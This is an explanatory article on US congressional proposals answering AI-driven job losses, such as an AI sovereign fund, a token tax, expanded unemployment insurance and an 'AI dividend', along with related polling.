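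In the United States, members of Congress have proposed various bills on AI and jobs, many of them about training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Sanders' bill comes closest to a basic income. It would create a public fund to hold a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that a first dividend of 5% would give everyone in the country about $1,000. Recipients in Texas and Illinois got twelve times as much each year.

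A House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would introduce a version of the token tax that Amodei suggested in 2025. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A 3% tax on the roughly $100 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July would pay for about 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Fortune whether they support such taxes.

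Senator Ron Wyden's bill, introduced on 23 October, would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to as long as 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The number of unemployed people would have to more than double before benefits could last 52 weeks. OpenAI proposed a similar automatic trigger in April.

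Other bills would mainly collect information or subsidise training. One bipartisan bill would track layoffs in which AI played a substantial part. Most of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came from hiring, so a count of layoffs would miss much of it.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who wrote most of the bills on taxes and income support, won control of Congress in November, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

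Even people who expect AI to reduce the demand for labour disagree about whether the government should give people cash. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to spend the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that when employers compete for workers, people can demand better pay and conditions. His plan depends on people who lose other work being able and willing to do these jobs, and some, such as accountants, may not be suited to care work.

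### What voters have said

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, put an "AI dividend" at the centre of his 2026 campaign. He said that AI companies use "our collective intellectual property" and that citizens should get "royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). On this argument, people are owed the money whether or not AI takes their jobs. Talarico also promised a higher minimum wage, universal child care and help with buying a first home, so votes for or against him are weak evidence of what Texans think about the dividend.

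In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% of Americans supported a universal basic income to help workers displaced by AI. In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, without mentioning AI, and found 45% in favour and 54% against. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither covered the dividend from publicly owned shares in AI companies that Sanders and Talarico now propose.
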